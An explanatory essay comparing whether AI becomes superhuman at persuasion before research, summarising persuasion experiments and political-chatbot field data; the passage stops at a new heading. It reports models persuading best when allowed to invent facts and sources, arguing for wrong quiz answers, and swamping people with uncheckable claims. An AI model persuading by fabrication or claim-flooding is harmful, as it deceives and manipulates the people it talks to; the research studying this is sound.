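# Whether AI Could Out-Persuade Humans Before It Out-Researches Them

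## The claim and the two thresholds it compares

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's minds in conversation and now also do part of the work of scientific research. People who build or study these systems disagree about which ability will pass the human level first, or already has. The best-known prediction that persuasion will come first is from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In a post on X on 25 October 2023, he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that "some very strange outcomes" might follow. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites the post as a sign that people at the top of the industry worry about persuasive AI.

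### From "general intelligence" to research

Altman's forecast compares persuasion with general intelligence and does not mention research. General intelligence usually means the ability to do any intellectual task that a person can do, and research is only one such task. His forecast would still be correct if AI became superhuman at research first, then at persuasion, and only later at everything else. The claim that persuasion comes before research therefore does not follow from his forecast without another premise.

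One candidate is that research will be among the last intellectual skills AI masters. Altman gave this some support three weeks after the post, in The New York Times' *An Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), an episode of the podcast Hard Fork. He disliked the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), but said that before using it he would want to see a system come up with new ideas as well as learn existing ones. Isaac Newton, he said, could have read every mathematics textbook and talked to every professor without inventing calculus, because at some point he had to think of new ideas and test them. In Altman's view, the models of 2023 could not yet do this. His standard makes original research a requirement for general intelligence, so research can arrive no later than general intelligence does, though it could arrive much earlier.

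The other possible premise is that very little time will pass between superhuman AI research and superhuman general intelligence. If an AI that outdoes the best AI researchers soon builds one that outdoes everyone at everything, then a skill that arrives "well before" general intelligence probably arrives before superhuman AI research too. How plausible this premise is depends on how fast AI would improve once AI did the research, and informed people are unsure about that. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in issue 462 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that capabilities could explode, taper out or do anything in between.

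Altman's example was also more modest than the word "superhuman" suggests. He told Hard Fork that he was thinking of the 2024 US election and of AI tools that could persuade voters one at a time with tailored messages, which older operations could not do. By October 2025 his worry had changed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he described a world in which everybody talks to the same model and it subtly, unintentionally convinces them of something. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade. In the same conversation Altman saw a first "glimmer" of AI doing new science in GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, but he did not say whether this kind of persuasion or new science would come first.

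Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, wrote on 19 October 2026 that many people would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. "One-shotted" is video game slang for being defeated by a single blow. *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that Musk neither defined the term nor gave an example. People often quote the post alongside Altman's, but Musk didn't say which threshold AI would cross first. He was describing machines that are already superintelligent, which would presumably be superhuman at research as well.

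Clark, of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that AI systems were already better than humans at text-based persuasion. He also wrote that they were speeding up human researchers but did not yet show the "paradigm-changing creativity" needed to move the field forward in large steps. Together, these judgements put persuasion first, though Clark did not draw that conclusion himself. His newsletter, Import AI (2025), had already counted better-than-human persuasion among the old worries that had come true. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a rough date only for research. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it might be "only 1–2 years" until one generation of AI builds the next on its own.

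None of these people stated a threshold, and without one it is hard to have a clear disagreement. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, collected reactions to Altman's post for Fox News. Talking about the same systems in the same week, one commentator said that there was "nothing to it right now" and another said that "we are already at that point" with some AI technology.

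### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do through communication. It includes honest argument and manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning.

Some writers define persuasion more narrowly or more broadly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as a different thing that people often confuse with persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses it to cover convincing one person in dialogue, mass persuasion, capturing attention, building relationships, inventing new ideologies, and deception.

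*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that AI could become superhumanly persuasive by honest means. In Binder's view, the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. An AI could be far better than any human at spotting actions that benefit both the other person and itself, or whoever runs it. Binder compares such an AI to a financial market maker, who earns a cut on each trade by making it possible and leaves customers better off too. Honest persuasion then sets a minimum for how persuasive AI can become, and Binder expects that minimum to be well above the human level for a sufficiently intelligent model. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that people might not be able to detect superhuman persuasion by looking for false statements, because there may be none.

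Superhuman persuasion means persuading better than the best humans at a stated task, so a claim about it must name the task and the humans. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a good example in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which finds that AI can do better than human experts at changing a person's views in a brief exchange of text messages. This result does not cover speeches, television, or the slow influence of a trusted friend.

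For persuasion in the broad sense, Linch proposes four tiers, and calls them crude:

- the median human;
- the median professional at the professional's own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating;
- the human peak, with Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion and Donald Trump on television as examples;
- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than the human peak in several important dimensions.

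Linch's best guess in October 2026 was that AI was between the median human and the median professional. This is compatible with the AI Security Institute's finding, because an AI can beat experts at one narrow task and still be mediocre across the whole family of tasks.

### What counts as research

Research skill also comes in levels. The lowest is solving problems that someone else has posed, where there is a way to tell whether an answer is right. Often a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof or a program that comes with tests, and such problems are called checkable tasks. The next level is carrying out a whole project, which means designing the experiments, running them, finding out why they failed and deciding what the results mean. The highest is choosing what to work on, which requires a sense of what is worth years of effort. Newton's decision to stop reading and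 start inventing belongs at this level, as does the creativity that Clark found missing.

The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Clark describes an automated system from Recursive, a start-up that wants to build AI able to improve itself. The system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment, which looks a lot like a whole project. It set records on three tasks: training a small language model to the highest performance on a small computing budget, training one to a given performance as fast as possible, and making programs for AI chips run closer to the limits of the hardware. But progress on each task is measured by a number, and the system worked towards an objective it was given. Recursive wrote that the approach does especially well when the goal is well-defined, measurable and quick to evaluate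 repeatedly. "Superhuman at research" is therefore as incomplete as "superhuman at persuasion" unless one specifies whether it means set problems or whole research programmes.

Research on AI itself matters most for power. If AI does the research that makes AI more capable, the improved AI can do the next round of research better, and so on. This is the research feedback loop, and Clark thinks a version that still involves humans has begun. A company or country ahead in the loop could use its lead in any other field that AI can improve, including persuasion. Persuasion has no such direct loop, because winning an argument does not make an AI better at arguing, although it may gain money, votes or allies for whoever runs the AI.

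### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from experiments with a similar design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. In its first study, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them an AI or human persuader, and the two exchanged text messages. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadee rated the same position again. A control group instead talked to ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic.

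Because people are assigned to groups at random, the groups are similar on average in age, politics and stubbornness, so a difference between them afterwards must come from the conversation or from luck. People often answer a question slightly differently the second time, and a friendly chat on any subject may make them more agreeable. The control group also answers twice and has a chat, but without the persuasion, so comparing against it removes both effects. The rating before the conversation lets researchers account for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise.

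The effect is the average rating after persuasion minus the average rating in the control group, in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale. If persuadees end at an average of 55 and the control group at 50, the effect is 5 pp. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the researchers hired ordinary members of the public online as persuaders, who achieved an effect of 4.7 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 6.1. The interval reflects how much chance could have affected the estimate. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. An interval entirely above zero means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. To test whether AI is more persuasive than a group of humans, researchers estimate the difference between the two effects and check whether the interval around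 that difference excludes zero.

An effect of 4.7 pp is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. It could come from everybody moving about five points, or from one person in ten moving 47 points while the rest did not move.

### How training by reward works

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, then shape its behaviour and skills through further training, called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

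The source of the score therefore matters a great deal. A computer can score a checkable task automatically, for example by checking whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. For persuasion, the real score is whether a person's mind changed, and measuring that takes minutes of someone's time and usually a payment.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using a reward model, a second model that predicts the score. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict how much each reply would shift a persuadee's belief. At every turn, the persuading AI produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. The reward model only selected among replies. Full training by reward would go further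 and use the scores to change the persuading AI itself.

Tadepalli contrasts checkable tasks with "fuzzy" ones, whose results are hard to evaluate, and classes both persuasion and AI research as fuzzy. That seems only partly right for AI research, because solutions to well-defined problems are often checkable there too. Running a whole project and choosing what to work on are much closer to persuasion in how hard they are to evaluate.

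### Different thresholds, different answers

The claim is true if the persuasion threshold is beating human experts at changing people's stated views in a short text conversation, and the research threshold is choosing what to work on better than the best scientists do. AI had passed the persuasion threshold by June 2026, when Clark still judged that it lacked the creativity for major advances in research.

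The claim is false if the persuasion threshold requires reaching the highest of Linch's tiers across the whole family of abilities, and the research threshold requires only setting records on problems with a measurable score. Recursive's system has set such records, while Linch places AI well short of the human peak in persuasion.

The comparison that matters most for power is between broadly superhuman persuasion and superhuman skill at whole programmes of AI research. Linch estimates that the persuasion threshold is some way off, and the one to two years Amodei gave for AI to build its successor without human help have not yet passed. Altman's 2023 post is still a forecast for these two thresholds.

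## How AI out-persuades expert humans in text conversations

In short text conversations, AI systems now change people's stated political views more than champion debaters or professional canvassers do. The evidence dates from 2026. Earlier comparisons mostly found a tie or a modest lead for AI, and few of them tested AI against skilled persuaders.

### A short history of the comparison

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, one of the first systematic tests of AI persuasion. It chose 28 subjects on which few people have fixed opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. Human participants and several versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims, and the most persuasive human received a bonus. Other participants rated their support for a claim from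 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. The human arguments changed the ratings most, but their small lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, could have been luck. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before.

The human writers had no training in persuasion, and readers could not reply. Claude's score was also an average over four sets of instructions, the most effective of which allowed it to make up facts and sources. Someone who used only that set would have got more persuasive writing from Claude than the average score indicates.

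Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested short debates of several rounds rather than single messages. Participants debated either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent had demographic details about them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the study had 900 participants and that GPT-4 with those details raised the odds of persuading someone by 81% compared with a human who lacked them. From even odds, that would raise the chance of persuasion from 50% to about 64%. The comparison changes both the debater and the information, so it does not isolate GPT-4's effect.

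In both of these tests the participants had little reason to care about the outcome. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both sides for results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader chatted with them throughout, steering them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and humans 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was about 10 points when it argued for wrong answers and 3.5 points when it argued for right ones. People who took the quiz alone already got 70% right, which left less room for honest persuasion to show an effect.

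Not every AI model had a clear lead over humans. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, the overall difference from humans was small enough to be chance, although DeepSeek did beat them at promoting wrong answers. Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points at the start by about one point per question, which would leave roughly four points by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. Among quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, compliance with Claude later fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. People apparently learned to discount Claude after noticing that it had argued for a wrong answer, so a single conversation may overstate how well a dishonest AI can persuade someone it talks to repeatedly.

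Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. AI's average lead was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09) in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

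Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so that average is hard to interpret. Seven of the 12 results came from single messages, and five of the 12 came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are older than the model behind most of the positive findings. When the researchers analyzed all the study features together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis estimated six quantities from 12 results, and they warned that it might be fitting noise. Old models and single messages don't fully explain the average, because nearly half of the participants came from two experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet held political conversations. When the literature search ended in May 2025, "about as persuasive as people" was a fair summary of the evidence.

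### Four experiments against prepared humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give humans every chance to out-persuade AI by testing several groups of human persuaders, starting with ordinary members of the public. Between 16 October 2025 and 13 May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data so that they could not pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI.

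Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten British policies, each stated with its main drawback. One policy was that the UK should keep the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money and leaves an unelected head of state. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study by several of the same researchers.

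| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour; £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of live practice; choice of issues | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
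| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour; the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

AI's effect was about 12.9 percentage points, more than 1.5 times the elite debaters' effect. The confidence intervals for all four leads are entirely above 3 percentage points.

The tournament winners came from a separate three-week contest in which 1,154 members of the public held 9,475 conversations over four elimination rounds. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth back to face the AI. This group moved opinion by 2.5 percentage points more than random laypeople did.

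The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. Early AI debating systems had been much weaker than debaters at this level. The debaters voted on which ten policies the experiment would use, choosing those they expected to argue best, and every other group had to argue the same ones. Their bonus depended on how well they did relative to the AI. A debater who matched it would have earned £15 per conversation, but they averaged £8.50.

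The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. They did slightly worse than the debaters, perhaps partly because they had less preparation and no say in the issues. Text was also an unfamiliar medium for them, since canvassers usually speak to people face to face.

An average can conceal a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 pp, below the AI's 13.9 pp in those experiments. This is weaker evidence about individuals than it sounds. Most persuaders held between about eight and 25 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely, so the statistical method pulls each estimate towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored above the AI by a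 margin that would be statistically significant on its own. But about 16 would do so by luck if every human were exactly as good as the AI, so these three scores are not evidence that any persuader was better than the AI.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was larger among persuadees who initially disagreed with the policy (8.7 pp) than among those who already leaned towards it (3.7 pp), perhaps because people near the top of the scale have little room to move. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. About one in twenty persuadees dropped out before giving a final rating, and in the first two experiments those who talked to humans dropped out more often. AI still led when the researchers made the least favourable assumptions about how this could have distorted the result.

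### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at board games by studying the machines that beat them. To see whether persuasion works the same way, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 returned. They spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI and read its instructions. The tool also showed them their old conversations and how far each had shifted the persuadee, and it could generate what the AI would have written at any point in them.

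The debaters became more like the AI. Their messages were 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their effect on opinion reached 9.7 percentage points, the largest of any human group, but that was only about 1 point more than on their first attempt, and the difference could have been due to chance.

The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after it. (The table shows 4.6 pp rather than 6.0 because it compares them with the AI's average over three experiments, and the AI did less well in the third.) Eight hours of coaching is short, and learning a new style of arguing might take months. But these were experienced competitors with money at stake, about six weeks to prepare and direct access to their opponent's methods.

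### Asking for real money

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give money, rather than just agree with a policy. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either the AI or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated.

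In the latest version of the paper, the AI's lead over the canvassers is 14.7 pp, or nearly 15 pence per persuadee, and its effect is more than three times theirs. An earlier version, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, put the lead at 10.8 pp, with effects of 17.2 pp for the AI and 6.4 pp for the canvassers. The AI is clearly ahead in both versions, but the multiple is much less certain than the lead. In the earlier version, the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pp, so the ratio of the two effects could take a wide range of values.

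According to the earlier version, the AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did. Potential donors rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and getting people to plan how they would give. The AI's instructions covered only one of the seven. These ratings came after the donation, though, and people who had just given money may have thought better of whoever asked for it.

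The experiment matters because changing people's attitudes does not always change their actions. Several of the same researchers had previously found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions. AI's advantage might therefore have disappeared once money was involved, but it didn't. However, giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment.

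### Where the advantage comes from

AI writes far faster than people do. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Over six replies, that comes to roughly 1,800 words from the AI and 320 from the debater.

A longer reply has room for more facts. The researchers used an automated system to pick out every checkable claim a persuader made and look it up on the web. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. Coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five.

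In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether speed and length were responsible by making one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its replies to an average of about 51 words. Because the models followed word limits only loosely, some running over and others under, the researchers gave each model a new target every day. The new target was (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already completed. For example, if the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, its target for the second half is 42, which would bring its overall average to 51.

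Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and lost its lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted AI in the same experiment. Persuadees were randomly assigned between the two versions, so this is good evidence that the limits caused the drop.

Speed and length therefore explain the AI's lead over the strongest humans, but much less of its total effect. When both were limited to human levels, the AI kept about 70% of that effect and was as persuasive as champion debaters who had practised on the same issues for weeks.

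### What the number of claims explains

The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to claim density, the number of checkable claims per conversation. Persuadees' ratings support this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings most on the two questions about information: the strength of its arguments and how much the persuadee had learned. Both fell by about 12 percentage points, while ratings for being enjoyable and making people feel understood fell by six or seven. Persuadees also found the slowed AI more humanlike, so a loss of human warmth can hardly be the main reason it persuaded less.

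Second, each group's average number of claims correlated with its persuasive effect, accounting for 89% of the variation between groups. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from five to ten counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so each additional claim adds less than the last. Finally, after they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference in persuasive effect between humans and the unrestricted AI was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

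These results don't prove that the claims themselves cause the persuasion, because the limits changed the AI's speed, message length and number of claims all at once. Long, immediate answers may seem like a sign of expertise, or give the AI room to respond to every objection. A figure of 89% across a handful of group averages is also weak evidence about why one conversation works and another fails. A cleaner test would keep length and speed constant and vary only the number of claims.

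One comparison fits the theory poorly. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made fewer than five, yet they were equally persuasive. The debaters presumably made up for their fewer claims in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments or reading the other person better.

Accuracy made little difference to how persuasive a conversation was, even though some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude persuaded best when it was free to invent evidence. The pace of the claims helps to explain why persuadees did not resist. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new one arrived about every 23 seconds, and few people could check more than a fraction of them. The quiz takers who turned against Claude were better placed to resist because they were confident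 that they already knew the answer.

If accuracy matters so little, people may be responding more to the appearance of evidence than to the evidence itself. Liu and colleagues found something similar in their quiz. Of the language features they tested, Claude's use of words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", best accounted for its lead. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive overall, which suggests that confidence alone is not enough. The number of words mattered less once they took the other features into account. Their persuaders argued over quiz answers and wrote much shorter messages, so each explanation could be right for its own task.

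### How much remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of the change had lasted. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, about 15% of its original size. The conversations had taken place between mid-October 2025 and mid-May 2026, about four to eleven months earlier.

This also limits how large the AI's lead over humans can be in the long run. If the AI's whole effect is 1.9 pp, it cannot still be 4.6 pp ahead of the debaters unless the debaters' conversations eventually pushed people the other way. The AI's advantage is in changing what people say at the end of a conversation. That can be enough when people act immediately, as the donors did, because the charity keeps the money even if their enthusiasm fades. It matters much less when the goal is a lasting change of opinion.

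### Which humans, and under which conditions

AI has a strong claim to being superhuman at one persuasion task, changing a stranger's stated view on a policy in a typed conversation of roughly 15 minutes. The main doubt is whether its opponents were the best humans at that task. Competitive debaters train to persuade judges who know the rules of debate, and canvassers train to talk to people in person. Hardly anyone makes a career of changing strangers' political opinions by text message, so the task may not have a true human champion yet. The experiments also included nobody from Linch's tier of peak human persuaders.

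All the conversations took place in text, where writing fast helps most. An AI could not speak 294 words in a second and be understood. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better by voice, on video or face to face, though they cite studies that make a large difference less likely. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In another, listening skilfully and without judgement over video did not make people more persuasive. Neither study compared experts with AI.

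The people being persuaded were strangers to their partners, so no past dealings had built or damaged trust. They earned about £12 an hour and focused on the conversation for longer than most people would on an unsolicited message. They had only a rating on a scale or at most £1 at stake. These conditions were the same for humans and AI, so they do not make the comparison unfair. But they may suit AI better, because a canvasser's ability to stop someone in the street and hold their interest gives no advantage when the study pays that person to stay.

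AISI funded the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and employs several of the researchers, so its similar finding is not independent confirmation.

Newer models have since replaced the six that took part, so the leads may be out of date. If so, they are most likely too low, because each generation of Claude in Anthropic's 2024 test was more persuasive than the one before. But if most of the lead comes from the amount of information in a conversation, a better model may not increase it much, because people can't read any faster.

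## Why success in experiments carries over weakly to elections and public opinion

In an experiment, researchers find the persuadees, pay for their time and measure their opinions a few minutes later. A campaign has to find people who are willing to talk, and the effect has to last until they vote. Its influence on a whole population is a product of four factors:

average shift = share of people reached × share of those who engage × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

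Because the factors multiply, one low value keeps the result low. Suppose a campaign contacts everybody, 1% of them talk to its chatbot, each conversation shifts opinion by 10 percentage points, and half of that shift lasts. The average lasting shift across everybody contacted is 0.05 percentage points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise that only to 0.1 percentage points.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use the political scientist John Zaller's simpler version of this account, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. They point out that research on AI persuasion has mostly measured acceptance.

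### How many people will talk to a political chatbot

Chen and colleagues, who work at Yale, also tested the first step in the field by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The first campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. They then offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two. A political campaign might do worse, because people tend to respond more often to universities than to other organisations.

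During the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Tadepalli, citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), reports that 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign answered, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Vector Political, a company that sells such chatbots, gave a higher response rate of 5–10% in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, and said that 10–20% of those who respond go on to ten or more texts.

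Before Wisconsin's April 2026 state Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate had a chatbot text voters the group had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

| Where | Share who replied | Share who had a longer exchange |
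|---|---|---|
| Yale advertisement with $1 payment | 1.2% | 0.9% (two or more messages) |
| Midterm campaign cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 0.17–0.34% (an hour or more) |
| Vector Political's clients | 5–10% | 0.5–2% (ten or more texts) |
| Wisconsin court election | about 0.9% | not given |

Except for the Yale figures, these numbers come from campaigns or vendors, and the highest come from a company with a product to sell. Even by the highest figures, at most about one person in 50 had a long exchange.

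Low reply rates are weak evidence of how well the AI persuades, because a human usually makes the first contact. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter answers. Many voters also dislike political texts from anyone. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said that AI is not best used to rescue "channels that people already hate".

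Keeping texts short enough for a phone may also make AI less persuasive, since length helped AI beat experts in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, advises campaigns to open with one sentence, an introduction and a question.

### From 100,000 texts to an average shift

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and gets the response that Tadepalli describes. About 1,700 reply, and 170 to 340 of them stay. If those who stay each move by 13.9 pp, the AI's effect in the first two experiments against skilled humans, the average shift across all 100,000 voters is about 0.02 to 0.05 pp.

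The calculation assumes that voters who stay are as persuadable as paid participants, that everyone else's views stay the same, that the effect does not fade, and that nobody passes the arguments on to friends. Changing one assumption at a time gives a rough idea of which ones matter.

| Assumption | Average shift over everyone texted |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.02–0.05 pp |
| Everyone who replies moves by the full 13.9 pp | 0.24 pp |
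| Vector Political's response rates | 0.07–0.28 pp |
| Only 15% of the shift lasts | 0.004–0.007 pp |

Even the most generous row is under a third of a point on a 100-point scale, and that scale measures agreement, not votes. Chen and colleagues estimate that a conversation produces a lasting gain of about 5 pp in the share of people who support a position, which they treat as one extra vote for every 20 conversations. At that rate, the 170 to 340 long conversations would yield about nine to 17 votes. In Wisconsin, 10,000 replies would yield about 500 votes, even if every reply had led to a full conversation. Wisconsin's election was lopsided, but vote gains of this size could decide an extremely close one.

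### Experiments during real elections

The example uses an effect on policy opinions, while elections are mostly about candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on opinions of candidates in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature. They ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections, randomly assigning people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 5,800 people took part, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science.

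The AI changed candidate preferences in all three countries. In the American experiment, which had over 2,000 participants and conversations of about six minutes, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, according to the think tank AEI. In a smaller American experiment with 500 people, the AI moved opinion on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics by roughly 10 to 14 points, Smithsonian Magazine reported.

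People probably know much more about a presidential candidate than about a ballot measure, and have stronger loyalties, so a smaller effect for the candidate makes sense. Replacing 13.9 pp with 3.9 pp in the texting example reduces the average shift to between 0.007 and 0.013 pp.

Lin and colleagues report larger effects on candidate preference than video advertisements typically have, and The Spokesman-Review put the ratio at about four to one. Chen and colleagues got a different result when they randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a video. In their first experiment, with 5,198 participants, a chatbot arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants did about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher. In the second, with 5,267 participants and three policies, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did as well as the chatbot on one measure and slightly better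 on the other.

There are two likely reasons for the difference. First, Lin and colleagues compared their chatbot with the usual effect of advertisements in earlier research, while Chen and colleagues compared theirs with particular videos, including the teacher's video, chosen because it had worked very well before. Second, Chen and colleagues' chatbots wrote little, and their instructions emphasised rapport, vulnerability and active listening rather than large amounts of information. In the second experiment, the typical chatbot wrote 281 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the AI in the experiments against debaters wrote in an average reply. The tie is therefore evidence about one style of chatbot, and newer models that supply more facts would probably do better.

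Participants in the Nature experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautioned that the effects might not appear in real political environments. Knowing in advance could have made participants more resistant, in which case the experiments understate the effect. But every participant had also agreed to have the conversation, which is the bigger difference from a real campaign.

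### How much of the shift lasts

Estimates of how much of the effect lasts vary widely, partly because researchers waited for different lengths of time before measuring it again. About a third of the shift in the Nature experiments remained when Lin and colleagues contacted participants again weeks later, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first experiment moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points (57%) remained after five weeks. The teacher's video kept almost the same share of its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 15% remained after four to eleven months.

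Conspiracy beliefs may be an exception. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later. A conspiracy theory involves factual claims, and someone who has learned why a claim is false may keep that knowledge. Support for a policy also depends on values and party loyalty, and news and friends can reverse a change in it.

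A campaign can partly get around fading by holding its conversations in the last days before a vote. But that leaves less time to find people who will talk, so improving the fourth factor may worsen the first two.

### What a persuaded voter costs

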